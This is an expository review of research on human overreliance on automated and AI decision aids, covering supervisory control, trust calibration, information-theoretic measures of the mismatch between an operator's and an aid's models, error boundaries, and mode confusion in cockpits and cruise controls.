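# Overreliance on AI decision aids: mental models, calibration and mode confusion in supervisory control

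## The supervisor, the decision aid and their models of the process

A decision aid is a system that gives a person information or advice but leaves the decision to them. Overreliance means following the aid when its advice is wrong. Engineers and psychologists have worked on this problem since at least the early 1980s, at first for power stations, chemical plants and aircraft, and now also for AI systems that advise people or act for them. The person at the controls has a mental model, an internal picture of how the process works and what state it is in, while the aid uses a computer model of the same process. Much of this work starts from the observation that these two models can differ.

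In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that advised operators at Google's data centres on how to run the cooling plant. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand. Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators said they had learned new practices this way, such as spreading the cooling load over more pieces of equipment. This practice runs against the intuition that running fewer machines uses less power. An operator seeing such advice for the first time cannot tell from the recommendation alone whether the computer model captures something about the plant that the operator's mental model lacks, or whether it has extrapolated badly from its data and the advice will waste energy or overheat a room. Gamble and Gao were writing for the company, and their account has no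 example of advice that an operator was right to refuse.

### What a supervisor does

The operator in this case practises supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a computer that runs a process, monitors it and steps in when needed. The term comes from an analogy with a manager, who gives subordinates general directives to turn into detailed actions and receives summaries from them. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a US National Research Council workshop, gives a strict and a broad definition. Under the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop by itself, reading sensors and adjusting equipment with only general authorisation from the supervisor. The broad definition also covers a computer that condenses data into displays, or expands a short command into detailed actions, without acting on feedback.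 The report's simplest example is a lift operator who sees a late passenger and presses "door open" to override the automatic closing.

Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, broke the supervisor's work into six tasks. In a cooling plant they would look roughly like this:

- plan: decide how cold the water must be and how much energy that may cost
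- teach: give the computer its commands, for instance a target temperature
- monitor: watch the automatic system carry them out
- detect failure or completion: notice that the temperature is not coming down, or that it has arrived
- intervene: take manual control in an emergency, or reprogram the computer
- learn: use the experience to plan better next time

Sheridan and Hennessy combine these tasks into five steps and describe their timing. The supervisor alternates between monitoring and small adjustments at very short intervals, goes from intervening back to giving new instructions at longer ones, and uses what was learned in planning over the longest. Each task depends on the mental model. Planning requires predicting what an action will do, and noticing a failure requires some expectation of what should have happened.

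Sheridan's scheme is still in use. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers supervise AI coding agents on tasks of about 40 minutes and asked each to draw the workflow. They replaced his stages with seven, including "wait" and "review", which his list did not name separately.

### Operator, aid and process

Sheridan drew the arrangement as three boxes joined by arrows: the human operator, with a mental model inside; the decision aid, with a computer model inside; and the controlled process. The operator sends commands (U) to the process and receives measurements (Y) from it. The aid has access to some of the commands (U′) and to its own set of measurements (Y′). The operator sends questions (Q) to the aid, which returns answers or advice (A). The true state of the process is X, which Sheridan calls "knowable only experimentally".

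The prime on Y′ matters because, as Sheridan notes, either set of measurements can contain items missing from the other. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned system for large commercial buildings that takes in 50 selected measurements every five minutes. An operator walking past a pump might hear it start to knock, a noise that may not show up in any of those measurements. The operator, however, cannot hold in mind the roughly 10,000 five-minute records that the computer model draws on for each month of operation. The person and the aid can therefore reach different predictions even when each processes its own measurements correctly.

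*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) describes a simulated formaldehyde plant in which a suggestion box gives the root cause of a predicted failure before any alarm has gone off. The box is designed to warn operators early, but this means they must accept or reject its diagnosis before they can check it against the alarm list.

Divergence here means a difference between two models that changes a prediction. Sheridan and Hennessy identify several places where it can arise. The operator's mental model can differ from the real system, the computer model can differ from both, and even the designer's understanding may not match what the designer built.

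Sheridan's diagram leaves out the operator's model of the aid, meaning the operator's beliefs about what the aid does, when it is right and when it fails. He limits the operator's mental model to the process, its surroundings and the objectives. Sheridan and Hennessy come closer when they list the questions that operators ask about their equipment, such as whether to believe a warning indicator or whether an emergency subsystem will work when put to the test. The model of the aid needs separate treatment because someone can understand a cooling plant very well without knowing when its advisory software goes wrong.

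Sheridan also drew a version with an experimenter outside the arrangement. The experimenter can set the task, choose and train the operator, and give the aid a computer model "of any quality or correspondence with reality". Control over the aid's model makes it possible to study overreliance experimentally, because a researcher who has planted wrong advice knows when a person ought to reject it.

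### Advising and acting

Sheridan distinguishes two uses of a computer model. An automatic controller uses the model to estimate quantities that are awkward to measure, and acts on the estimates. A decision aid uses the model to advise a person, who then acts. He compares the aid to a research staff and the controller to a production staff.

Google's data center cooling system at first only made recommendations, which operators complained took too much effort and supervision to implement. In 2018 the company announced that the system now adjusted the cooling directly. It checks proposed actions against safety limits that the operators define, and operators can switch from AI control back to the older rules at any time. Gamble and Gao put the average energy saving under direct control at around 30 percent, within an operating range that the company had narrowed for safety. MIT Technology Review's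 *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) gives around 40 percent for the advisory version.

For the operator, the change is larger than those figures suggest. The plant used to act on a recommendation only after someone decided that it should. Now it follows the computer unless someone objects, so an operator who does nothing has in effect agreed. The word "recommendations" can hide this difference. Luo and colleagues use it too, but their system is a controller by the distinction above, because its recommendations go to the building's management software, which carries them out after its own safety checks.

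### Trust, reliance and three kinds of calibration

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. Operators report trust when they mark "I am confident in this system" on a questionnaire. Reliance is behaviour, such as carrying out the system's recommendation. The two often go together, but Lee and See point out that someone may trust an automatic system and still not use it, because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it is more trouble than it is worth.

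Overreliance means following the aid when it is wrong. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Underreliance is the opposite error, rejecting the aid when it is right. An operator who had refused to spread the cooling load, and so lost the saving, would have made this error. Lee and See also describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call the two errors misuse and disuse.

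According to Sheridan and Hennessy, operators act on how trustworthy they perceive an aid to be, whether or not that perception is accurate. An operator with too little trust spends time checking low-level functions and, if trust is low enough, prefers to do the job by hand. But Sheridan and Hennessy also cite a 1982 study by Wood, which found that relatively inexperienced operators sometimes handed a task to a computer algorithm even though readily available evidence showed that they could do it better and faster themselves.

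The word "calibration" has three meanings in this literature, and they are easy to confuse.

Sheridan uses the term "model calibration" for how closely the expectations in one model match those in another, or match the truth, and he gives formulas for measuring it. If the operator expects a change of setting to cool the water by two degrees and the computer model predicts five, the two are poorly calibrated to each other, whichever is right.

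Lee and See define trust calibration as the match between a person's trust in automation and the automation's capabilities. They call trust that exceeds those capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust.

Confidence calibration is how closely the probabilities an aid states match how often it is right. If it gives a hundred recommendations a probability of 80 percent and about eighty prove correct, its confidence is well calibrated. People can be tested in the same way. Sheridan and Hennessy report that, by the time they wrote, the US Weather Service had spent some 15 years collecting probability judgements from its forecasters and feeding the results back to them.

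Doing well on one of these does not guarantee doing well on the others. An aid may give well-calibrated probabilities to an operator who never looks at them and accepts every recommendation. An operator may also trust an aid exactly as much as its average record warrants and still be unable to tell which individual recommendations are wrong.

### Why automation wears the operator's model away

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation erodes the operator's mental model of the process. She was writing about process plants in which a computer handles normal running and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Her central irony is that the person who must take over has had the least practice and must do so when the job is hardest.

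Several kinds of knowledge fade when an operator only watches a process for a long time, including manual skill, especially the sense of how far and how fast to move a control. An experienced operator shifts a process to a new level in a few smooth actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing around the target. A formerly skilled operator who has spent a long time only watching may perform like an inexperienced one. The operator then cannot easily tell whether the swings come from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

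Knowledge of how the process works fades too. People retrieve it readily only if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that it develops only through use and feedback. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute. She reported a concern that the automated plants then operating relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations could not be expected to have.

The operator also needs a current picture of what the plant is doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. An operator who has just been called in by an alarm has to act without it. Automatic control can also hide a problem, because it keeps compensating for a drifting variable until the drift is too large to correct.

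Watching the automation does not keep the operator's mental model up to date. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also argues that if a company installs a computer because human judgement is not good enough for the task, the human monitor has no sound basis for deciding which of the computer's decisions to accept. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) argue in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* that closely monitoring AI agents defeats the purpose of delegating to them, and that people do it badly anyway, so the useful work of supervision moves to planning and teaching beforehand and to learning afterwards.

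Bainbridge thought that advice had a milder form of the same drawback. An operator who follows instructions gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'" and reacts more slowly than one who worked out the sequence personally. Her paper argues from other people's studies and reports no experiment of its own, and the Google case seems to conflict with it, since the operators there said they had learned from the advice. A possible explanation is that these operators vetted each recommendation and carried it out themselves, so they used their knowledge and got feedback. If so, the effort they complained of helped teach them, and direct control removed it. Gamble and Gao do quote an operator who admired the new controller's use of winter conditions to produce colder water, but they give no evidence on whether that operator could run the plant as well without the controller.

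### From written rules to learned models

When Sheridan wrote, most decision aids were expert systems, programs that store a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules. These systems already worked on problems without time pressure, such as medical diagnosis, and engineers were planning them for nuclear power plants.

His report summarises a student experiment that shows how readily these models could be inspected. Frank Laritz gave five people a sealed box with two adjustable inputs, two outputs and a switch that selected one of four kinds of failure or none. After exploring the box, they wrote rules in ordinary words, for example that if the first input is high, the second is low and one output is well above the other, the box is in failure mode 1. They also specified what they meant by "high" and "low", and Laritz turned the rules and definitions into a working diagnostic program. The best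 set of rules identified all 13 test cases, while another person's set identified 6 by the same criterion.

Written rules also had limits. On a more complicated box, with Laritz himself as the expert, the program was correct on all single complete failures but on only 18 of 28 double failures and 4 of 8 partial ones. Double and partial failures had played no part in writing the rules. But a person who disagreed with such a program could look up the rule responsible. Sheridan proposed also showing the operator everything the computer would conclude from the rules, so that the operator could add more rules where the conclusions were weak.

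In the cooling plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, both kinds of model have controlled the same equipment. The conventional controller follows a "Sequence of Operations", a set of programmed rules for switching machines on and off and setting their targets. The learned replacement uses a group of neural networks trained on past data. It takes 62 inputs, the 50 measurements plus 12 values describing a possible action, and produces 25 predictions, one for energy use and 24 for quantities that must stay within limits. Every five minutes it evaluates about 100,000 possible actions and discards those likely to break a limit. It then normally picks the one with the lowest predicted energy use, after penalizing actions on which the networks disagree. In live tests at two sites, it used about 9 and 13 percent less energy than the rules did.

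This system usually switches off a chiller because that option scored best out of 100,000, so an operator who wants to know why has no rule to look up. The system also occasionally tries an action whose outcome is uncertain in order to gather data, so a strange choice may be an experiment. Bainbridge had already warned that an operator who disagrees with a computer must be able to trace its decision back to the point where their reasoning differs. She concluded that the computer would have to decide by methods, and at a speed, that a person can follow, even if that made it less efficient. Although the networks themselves are still hard to follow, Luo and colleagues made a small concession of this sort by having the system predict over a fixed period, partly because facility managers find that easier to understand than the usual mathematical discounting of the future.

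A decision aid's model can also change. Luo and colleagues retrained theirs every day on all the data collected so far, so an operator who learned in spring how it behaves may be wrong about it by summer. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) states more generally that operators find it harder to recognise when a system is outside its competence if its behaviour shifts over time.

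A learned model still makes predictions, and people can predict the same events. Sheridan and Hennessy suggested asking operators how likely the system is to respond in each possible way to each possible action, then checking their answers against what happens. This method works just as well when the decision aid's model is a neural network that nobody can interpret.

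## How to measure the gap between two models

An operator can state how likely the system is to respond in each possible way, and a computer model can usually give probabilities for the same outcomes. Sheridan proposed calculating two quantities from these probabilities. The first, which he called "knowledge", is how strongly the expectations concentrate on a few possibilities. The second is model calibration, though he admits that his formulas really measure miscalibration, because they give a larger number for a worse match.

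### Knowledge as a drop in entropy

Entropy measures, in bits, how widely a set of probabilities spreads over the possible states. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. If there are n states and all are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ n, the highest it can be. Sheridan defines knowledge as the drop from that maximum to the entropy of the model's actual expectations:

K = log₂ n − Σ p log₂(1/p)

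Here p is the probability of each state according to the model. With four possible states, the maximum entropy is 2 bits. A person who is certain which state holds has an entropy of 0, so K is 2 bits. With 16 states, K for a certain person is 4 bits, because certainty excludes more alternatives. Sheridan's last example also has 16 states, but the probability is 1/2 for one state, 1/4 for each of two others and 0 for the remaining 13. The entropy is (1/2 × 1) + (1/4 × 2) + (1/4 × 2) = 1.5 bits, so K is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5 bits.

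K does not depend on whether the expectations are right. A person who is certain of one state out of 16 scores 4 bits even if it is the wrong state. Sheridan accepts this because by "knowing" he means acting with certainty, and he remarks that we have all met people and machines that act with certainty and are wrong.

K also doesn't measure how much evidence supports an expectation. Sheridan mentions a coin that someone expects to land heads half the time, after seeing either many tosses or none. K is zero in both cases, although only the person who has seen the tosses has grounds for confidence.

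### Two measures of miscalibration

To measure miscalibration, Sheridan compares the probabilities p in the model under test with the probabilities q in a reference. The reference can be the truth or another model, human or computer. He offers two formulas:

- chi-square: C = Σ (p − q)² / p
- relative entropy: C = Σ q log₂(q / p)

Both are zero when the lists match. To see how they work, suppose the water in a cooling loop will not cool to its target temperature, and there are four possible causes.

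| Cause | Operator (p) | Aid (q) |
|---|---|---|
| Failing pump | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Faulty sensor | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Blocked filter | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stuck valve | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Each list has an entropy of 1.36 bits out of a possible 2, so the operator and the aid both hold 0.64 bits of knowledge. But the relative entropy between the two lists is 0.7 × log₂ 7 − 0.1 × log₂ 7, or 1.68 bits, and chi-square is 0.36/0.1 + 0.36/0.7, or 4.11. Both sides are 70 percent sure, so comparing only their certainty would miss that the operator is about to replace a sensor while the aid is recommending work on a pump.

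Both formulas divide by p, so both measures become infinite if the model under test gives a state a probability of zero and the reference does not. Sheridan thought this made sense. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in light of evidence, multiplies the earlier probability by a factor that depends on the evidence, so a probability of zero stays zero. An operator who reasons by this rule and has ruled out a pump failure will go on ruling it out however low the pressure falls.

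Real operators sometimes change their minds about things they were certain of, so an answer of "zero" may only mean "too unlikely to bother with". Small probabilities have a huge effect on the formulas, so one careless answer could outweigh the rest of a questionnaire. If the operator in the table put 0.001 on the pump instead of 0.1, and moved the difference to the sensor, relative entropy would rise from 1.68 to 6.32 bits and chi-square from 4.11 to 489.

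The score also depends on which list is the reference. If an operator gives a small probability to a cause that the aid has excluded, the score does not become infinite, but it would if the two lists were swapped.

For quantities such as temperature, Sheridan also allows simpler measures, including the average distance between two sets of values, the spread of the differences, and the correlation between the two sets. These measures can disagree too. If an operator always predicts a temperature two degrees too high, the predictions correlate perfectly with the true temperatures even though every one is wrong.

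### Four gaps, and why agreement is not accuracy

The same arithmetic can describe four different gaps.

| Gap | Expectations under test | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Mental model and process | What the operator predicts the plant will do | What the plant does |
| Computer model and process | What the aid predicts the plant will do | What the plant does |
| Mental model and computer model | What the operator predicts the plant will do | What the aid predicts the plant will do |
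| Model of the aid and the aid's behaviour | What the operator predicts the aid will do, and when it will be wrong | What the aid does, and when it is wrong |

The gap between operator and aid is the easiest to measure because measuring it doesn't require knowing what is wrong with the plant. A small gap does not prove that both are accurate.

Suppose the real cause of the warm water is the blocked filter. The operator and the aid each gave it a probability of 0.1, so each is log₂(1/0.1), or 3.32 bits, from the truth. If the operator now defers to the aid and adopts its probabilities, the gap between them falls from 1.68 bits to zero, but both remain 3.32 bits from the truth. If the sensor is faulty instead, deferring makes the operator less accurate, increasing their distance from the truth from 0.51 bits to 3.32 bits.

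An operator and an aid are especially likely to make the same error when they rely on the same source. Both may read the same broken sensor, or the aid's rules may come from the operator. Sheridan cites work by William Rouse in which people searching for faults tended to look for evidence that confirmed their guess and paid little attention to evidence against it. When an aid repeats the operator's guess, the agreement looks like confirmation even if the aid used no new evidence.

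Narayanan and Feigh (2025), in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, report that incompatible models led to dissonance between members of a mixed human and AI team and made their joint work worse. Designers therefore have a reason to make the operator's and the aid's models more alike, but an operator who adopts the aid's model becomes more accurate only where that model is better.

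### Aids built from people's own rules

Laritz's sealed-box experiment derived a computer model directly from a mental model, using rules that participants wrote in words such as "low" and "high". The box held a simple network of resistors, and a complete failure meant that one resistor was disconnected.

So that a program could use these words, Laritz treated them as fuzzy sets. Each participant drew a curve showing how well a word fitted each value of a variable, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. The program took the lowest value among conditions joined by "and" and the highest among those joined by "or". If an input was "low" to degree 0.8 and an output was "high" to degree 0.6, a rule requiring both had a truth value of 0.6. The program then named the failure with the highest truth value, if that value passed a threshold.

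The 13 test cases were a healthy box, the four complete failures, four pairs of simultaneous failures, and four partial failures. The best program got all 13 right, and the worst got 6.

The lower score partly reflects how the program chose its answers, as well as what the participant had understood. In three of the cases that the program got wrong, it rated the true failure and one other as equally true, and Laritz counted a tie as an error. The same rules and definitions scored 11 when he chose the answer by how often each failure's truth value exceeded 0.5, and 10 when he used the sum of its truth values. Up to five of the seven errors therefore came from the last step of the calculation, which the participant did not design.

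On the more complicated box, which had eight possible failures, the program built from Laritz's own rules got 31 of 45 cases right, and all its errors were on double or partial failures. This score is generous, because Laritz accepted an answer that named either of two simultaneous failures, and an operator who repaired only that one would still have a broken box. The other two ways of choosing an answer scored lower this time (29 and 28), and further work on the rules gained little.

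Sheridan concluded that such an aid cannot be expected to do well on failures that the expert never experienced. The experiment was small, but its result fits the worry about shared errors. If Laritz had checked the program's answer to a double failure against his own understanding of the box, he would have been judging the answer by much the same rules that produced it.

An aid can also have a worse model than the person it advises. LeMay and Wild (1988), in *Why some decision aids work and others do not*, describe a computer aid that did not improve the performance of expert operators, and they explore four possible reasons. One possibility is that the computer's model was wrong for the problem, so that a skilled operator's model was better than a standard statistical one. LeMay and Wild present data suggesting that this may have happened. The aid may also have provided only information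 that the operators already knew from experience, or presented so many possibilities that they ignored most of them.

They also suggest that some aids strengthen an operator's biases, because people think equipment is more reliable than it is. In that case the problem lies in the operator's model of the aid. An expert whose model of the process is better than the computer's might still defer to the computer, and better training about the process would not prevent this.

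### The error boundary

An operator deciding whether to follow a recommendation needs to know whether the aid is likely to be wrong in that case. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) use the term "error boundary" for the line between the cases an aid gets right and those it gets wrong. They define it as a function f that takes an input x and the aid's answer h(x), and returns "true" if the answer is correct and "false" if not.

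An error boundary differs from a decision boundary, which separates inputs that get one answer from those that get another. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a program that advises a doctor on whether to place a patient in a costly outpatient scheme. Its decision boundary separates the patients it recommends for the scheme from those it does not. Its error boundary separates the patients it is wrong about from everyone else. It might be wrong about older patients with high blood pressure and younger patients with low blood pressure. A doctor who knows this can override the program for those two groups and accept its advice for the rest, without knowing how it works. Bansal and colleagues therefore distinguish a mental model of how the system works from a mental model of when it errs.

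The function m is the doctor's own version of the boundary. It represents, for each patient, whether the doctor trusts the program to be right. Where m is "trust" but f is "false", the program is wrong and the doctor will follow its bad advice. If the program is right but the doctor distrusts it, the doctor will reject good advice.

An earlier paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), defined m over the same inputs x that the program uses. *Beyond Accuracy* instead defines m over x′, the features that the person can see. The prime marks a real difference, as it does on Y′ in Sheridan's diagram. The doctor may know that a patient is not taking the prescribed tablets, a fact missing from the electronic record, while the program may have trends in test results that the doctor has not looked at.

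Some error boundaries are harder to learn than others. Bansal and colleagues call a boundary parsimonious if a short description captures it, so "wrong for young patients with low blood pressure" is more parsimonious than the two-part rule above. They call it stochastic if the description holds only some of the time, for instance if the program is wrong for 90 percent of those young patients. A boundary can be stochastic because the outcome is partly random or because the program smooths over rare cases to avoid fitting noise. It can also seem stochastic when it isn't, because two patients who look identical to the doctor differ in the program's data.

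Knowing when an aid is likely to be wrong is more useful than knowing its average accuracy. Suppose an aid is right in 80 cases out of 100, and two operators both estimate its accuracy at 80%. One trusts it in exactly the 80 cases where it is right. The other trusts it in 80 cases picked at random, so on average follows 16 of its 20 wrong recommendations and rejects 16 of its 80 right ones. A questionnaire about the aid's overall reliability would not reveal this difference. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a video-game study in which participants who understood the conditions under which an AI failed were better at choosing when to use it.

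A change to the aid can move the boundary while the operator's mental model stays the same. Bansal and colleagues describe a measure called backward compatibility, which is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right. Suppose the aid above goes from 80 correct cases to 90 after an update, but still gets only 72 of the original 80 right. Its compatibility is 90 percent. The new version is better overall, but it fails in eight cases where the operator has learned to trust the aid.

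### Asking people to predict success

Sheridan suggested a way to test whether people know when they are likely to be right. The researcher asks an operator to predict whether each decision will succeed, then compares the predictions with the outcomes. On a graph of the results, the vertical axis shows how often the operator predicted success for decisions that succeeded, and the horizontal axis shows how often the operator predicted it for decisions that failed.

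If 60 of 100 diagnoses are right and 40 are wrong, an operator who predicted success for 48 of the right ones and 12 of the wrong ones is at 0.8 (48/60) on the vertical axis and 0.3 (12/40) on the horizontal. Perfect foresight would put the point in the top left corner. Guessing puts it somewhere on the diagonal, and always predicting success puts it at the diagonal's top right end. Skill at telling good decisions from bad ones moves the point towards the top left, while general self-confidence moves it towards the top right, so the graph separates the two.

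The method comes from signal detection theory, a way of analysing how well people or instruments pick out a signal from noise. Sheridan proposed it in 1984 but gave no results. He later applied the theory to trust in *Extending Three Existing Models to Analysis of Trust in Automation* (2019). The same graph works if operators predict the aid's success instead of their own. The operator who knows the error boundary exactly would then be in the top left corner, and the one who trusts at random would be on the diagonal, at 0.8 on both axes.

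Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, took a similar approach to measuring people's models of an aid. They note that earlier studies had generally relied on a proxy, such as how well the person and the AI performed together. In their study, 203 online workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated how many questions they had got right and how many another person or an AI system had got right. Participants who received no feedback estimated the AI's score at 3.0 points above their own on average, compared with 0.8 points above for another person's.

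The researchers had matched the AI systems to the human players topic by topic, so real differences in skill are unlikely to explain this. Feedback on the true scores corrected the estimates quickly over the first four to six sets and slowly after that. At the end, participants still rated the more accurate AI about 0.6 points above an equally accurate person. This method can show that someone overrates an AI on a topic such as art history, but an estimate of nine out of twelve does not show which three answers the person would doubt.

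People also have to guess how an aid will perform on cases they have never seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 19,000 examples of people seeing what a language model got right or wrong and judging where else it would succeed. These judgements followed consistent patterns. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models, such as GPT-4, could do worse than less capable ones on the cases people chose them for, because their successes and failures did not follow those patterns. A larger gap between a person's mental model of an aid and the aid's behaviour can therefore cancel out a gain in the aid's ability.

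### What the measures leave out

All these calculations assume that the person and the machine mean the same things by their terms. Sheridan imagined one person who assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "small" and 0.3 to "large", and another who assigns 0.6 and 0.4. If they mean the same things by both words, they are about 0.03 bits apart. If one person's "small" includes values that the other would call "large", the figure is a poor guide to what either expects to happen. In the cooling plant, the operator and the aid could give identical probabilities for a "high" water temperature, and so have a relative entropy of zero, even though the operator means above 30 degrees and the software's designer meant above 20. Sheridan raised this problem and said he had no solution.

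Coarse words also limit how much knowledge a person can express. If "low" covers four of 16 states equally well, an operator who is certain that the value is low can express at most 2 of a possible 4 bits of knowledge, however well they know the plant.

A person's mental model is also hard to elicit. *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction* (Sanchez, Yun and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a research workshop, lists methods including interviews, thinking aloud, comprehension scales, prediction tests, drawing and card sorting. Each rests on different assumptions about what a mental model is, so the results are difficult to compare. Someone who predicts a system's behaviour well but explains it badly would seem to have a good model in a prediction test and a poor one in an interview.

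In *Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, Sanchez, Vereschak and Deroy (2026) reviewed 88 studies and found that the choice between these methods depended more on the type of system and the habits of each research community than on theory.

AI agents make the problem more pressing because they act on a user's files and accounts. Sanchez, Yun and colleagues give the example of a user who wrongly believes that a coding agent cannot read the files listed in .gitignore, a list of files to be left out of a project's shared history. The user may unintentionally send sensitive data to an outside company. A questionnaire would reveal this belief only if its designer had thought to ask about .gitignore.

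A measurement also goes out of date. *Mental Models in Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) criticises research for usually treating decision-makers as static recipients of AI recommendations, when using an AI system can change how they think about the problem. Repeated testing would show such changes but would interrupt the work. In *Are you with me?*, Kowalyshyn and Scheutz (2026) propose looking for discrepancies between teammates' mental models in what they say to each other during a task, and sort these discrepancies into four types. Traditional methods depend on experts coding the team's behaviour afterwards, too late to correct a misunderstanding during the task. An operator who works alone and accepts recommendations with a click may produce no conversation to analyse.

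## Mode confusion and what the cockpit studies found

A person can understand an automatic system well and still be wrong about what it is doing at the moment. Many systems can behave in several ways, called modes, and an operator who loses track of the mode will predict the wrong behaviour. Much of the research on mode confusion comes from aircraft cockpits. The autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power, are controllers rather than decision aids, but the pilot still has to supervise them.

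### Modes in a lamp and a cruise control

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it responds to a given input or event. Degani, Kirlik and Shafto (1995), in *Modes in Supervisory Control Systems*, define it as "the system's manner of behavior". They add that a component can be in only one mode at a time. The full state of a machine with several components is the list of each component's current mode.

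Three more terms describe what can go wrong:

- mode error: an action that would be right in one mode, carried out when the system is in another
- mode confusion: the operator acts as if the system were in one mode when it is in another, which includes doing nothing when the real mode calls for action
- automation surprise: the system does something that the operator's mental model did not predict

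A bedside lamp with a single push-button has two modes, on and off, because the same press turns it on in one and off in the other. People rarely get this wrong, since the light shows which mode the lamp is in. During a power cut, however, the lamp is dark in both modes. Someone who presses the button to make sure the lamp is off, when it was already off, makes a mode error, and the lamp will light when the power returns.

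A car's cruise control has more modes. *Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) describes five combinations of machine and driver, which respond differently when the driver lifts a foot off the accelerator.

| Cruise control | Who controls the speed | Effect of releasing the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Off | Driver | Car slows |
| On, no speed set | Driver | Car slows |
| On, speed stored, driver has braked | Driver | Car slows |
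| Engaged, driver is pressing the accelerator to go faster | Driver | Car slows to the set speed, then the cruise control takes over |
| Active | Cruise control | None, as the foot is already off |

Whether two states count as different modes depends on the input. The states in the first three rows respond to the accelerator in the same way, but the "resume" button restarts automatic control only in the third.

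On a rainy night, Degani experienced what the fourth row describes. He had set the cruise control at 40 miles per hour in slow traffic, then pressed the accelerator when the traffic sped up and drove at 60 for about 10 miles. By the time he reached his exit, he had forgotten about the cruise control, and the car had no light to remind him. He lifted his foot, expecting to coast down the ramp and take the bend slowly. Just below 40, the cruise control took over with a jolt, and he lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection. His forgetting had no effect until he released the accelerator. In the terms above, releasing it was the mode error and the jolt was the automation surprise.

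Andre and Degani point out that the switches look the same in the second and fourth rows. A driver who understands the cruise control perfectly but does not remember setting a speed cannot tell from the controls what the car will do. Their argument depends on their own requirement that a driver should be able to tell the mode from the display without relying on memory. That seems reasonable for someone who is bored, tired and about to take a phone call, but a driver with a good memory would have avoided the error.

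Degani and colleagues trace mode problems to three sources, and each can occur without the others:

- The operator misidentifies the current mode, as Degani did on the ramp.
- The operator knows the mode but not how it behaves. A driver might know that the cruise control is active without knowing that it does not brake for the car in front.
- The operator cannot predict what the next change of mode will do. A driver might remember that the cruise control is engaged, but not expect it to take over at 40.

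More training could help with the last two. It would not have helped Degani, who needed an indicator light or a better memory.

In aviation, "mode confusion" often covers more than a mistake about which mode is active. Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes one description in which the crew believe they are in a different mode from the actual one and respond wrongly, and another in which they do not fully understand what the automation does in certain modes. Under the second description, a pilot who cannot explain a mode in a classroom counts as confused. The first description is narrower and more useful for explaining accidents, because it requires an action, or a failure to act, that an investigator can compare with the state of the machine.

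### When the mode changes without a command

Early research on mode error dealt with devices such as word processors. A typist who hits the wrong key can switch from inserting text to overwriting it, so the next few letters replace what was there. The typist caused the change, sees the damage at once, and can stop to undo it. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, a report for NASA, argue that this account does not fit an automated cockpit, where modes also change for reasons other than the pilot's actions and the aircraft keeps flying while the pilot works out what happened.

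The cockpit studies examined the flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route from shortly after take-off until landing. Pilots instruct it either by typing a route and its speeds and altitudes into a keyboard unit with many pages of data, or by setting an immediate target, such as a heading, with the knobs and buttons of a control panel. Abbreviations on the display in front of each pilot show which modes are active.

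A pilot can change the mode by pressing a button. The mode also changes automatically when the aircraft reaches a target, such as when it levels off at a selected altitude, and when the system acts to keep the aircraft within safe limits. On the Boeing 737-300, if a pilot selects a rate of climb too steep for the aircraft to maintain its speed, the system switches from "vertical speed" mode to "level change" mode, and the rate of climb can change sharply without further input from the pilot.

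The effect of a pilot's command can also depend on the situation. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which an aircraft came down short of the runway. The aircraft had a mode called "open descent", in which the engines idle and the automation ignores programmed altitude limits. Selecting a lower altitude does not normally trigger this mode, but it does if the aircraft is already closing in on a previously selected altitude, which at Bangalore meant being within 200 feet of it. Sarter and Woods infer that the pilot did not know he was that close, so he had no reason to expect or check for a mode change. The crew discovered the problem 10 seconds before impact, too late for the engines to recover from idle.

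These indirect changes are harder to follow than commanded ones because the pilot has no action of their own to remember. To anticipate one, the pilot must know the condition that triggers it and notice that the aircraft is about to meet it. The resulting error is often an omission, in which the crew let the aircraft carry on when they should have intervened, and the effect may take a long time to show.

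The way pilots monitor the mode display makes this worse. Little changes on it for most of a flight, so they look when they expect a change instead of watching continuously. If a pilot's mental model does not predict a change, the pilot has no reason to look when the display shows it.

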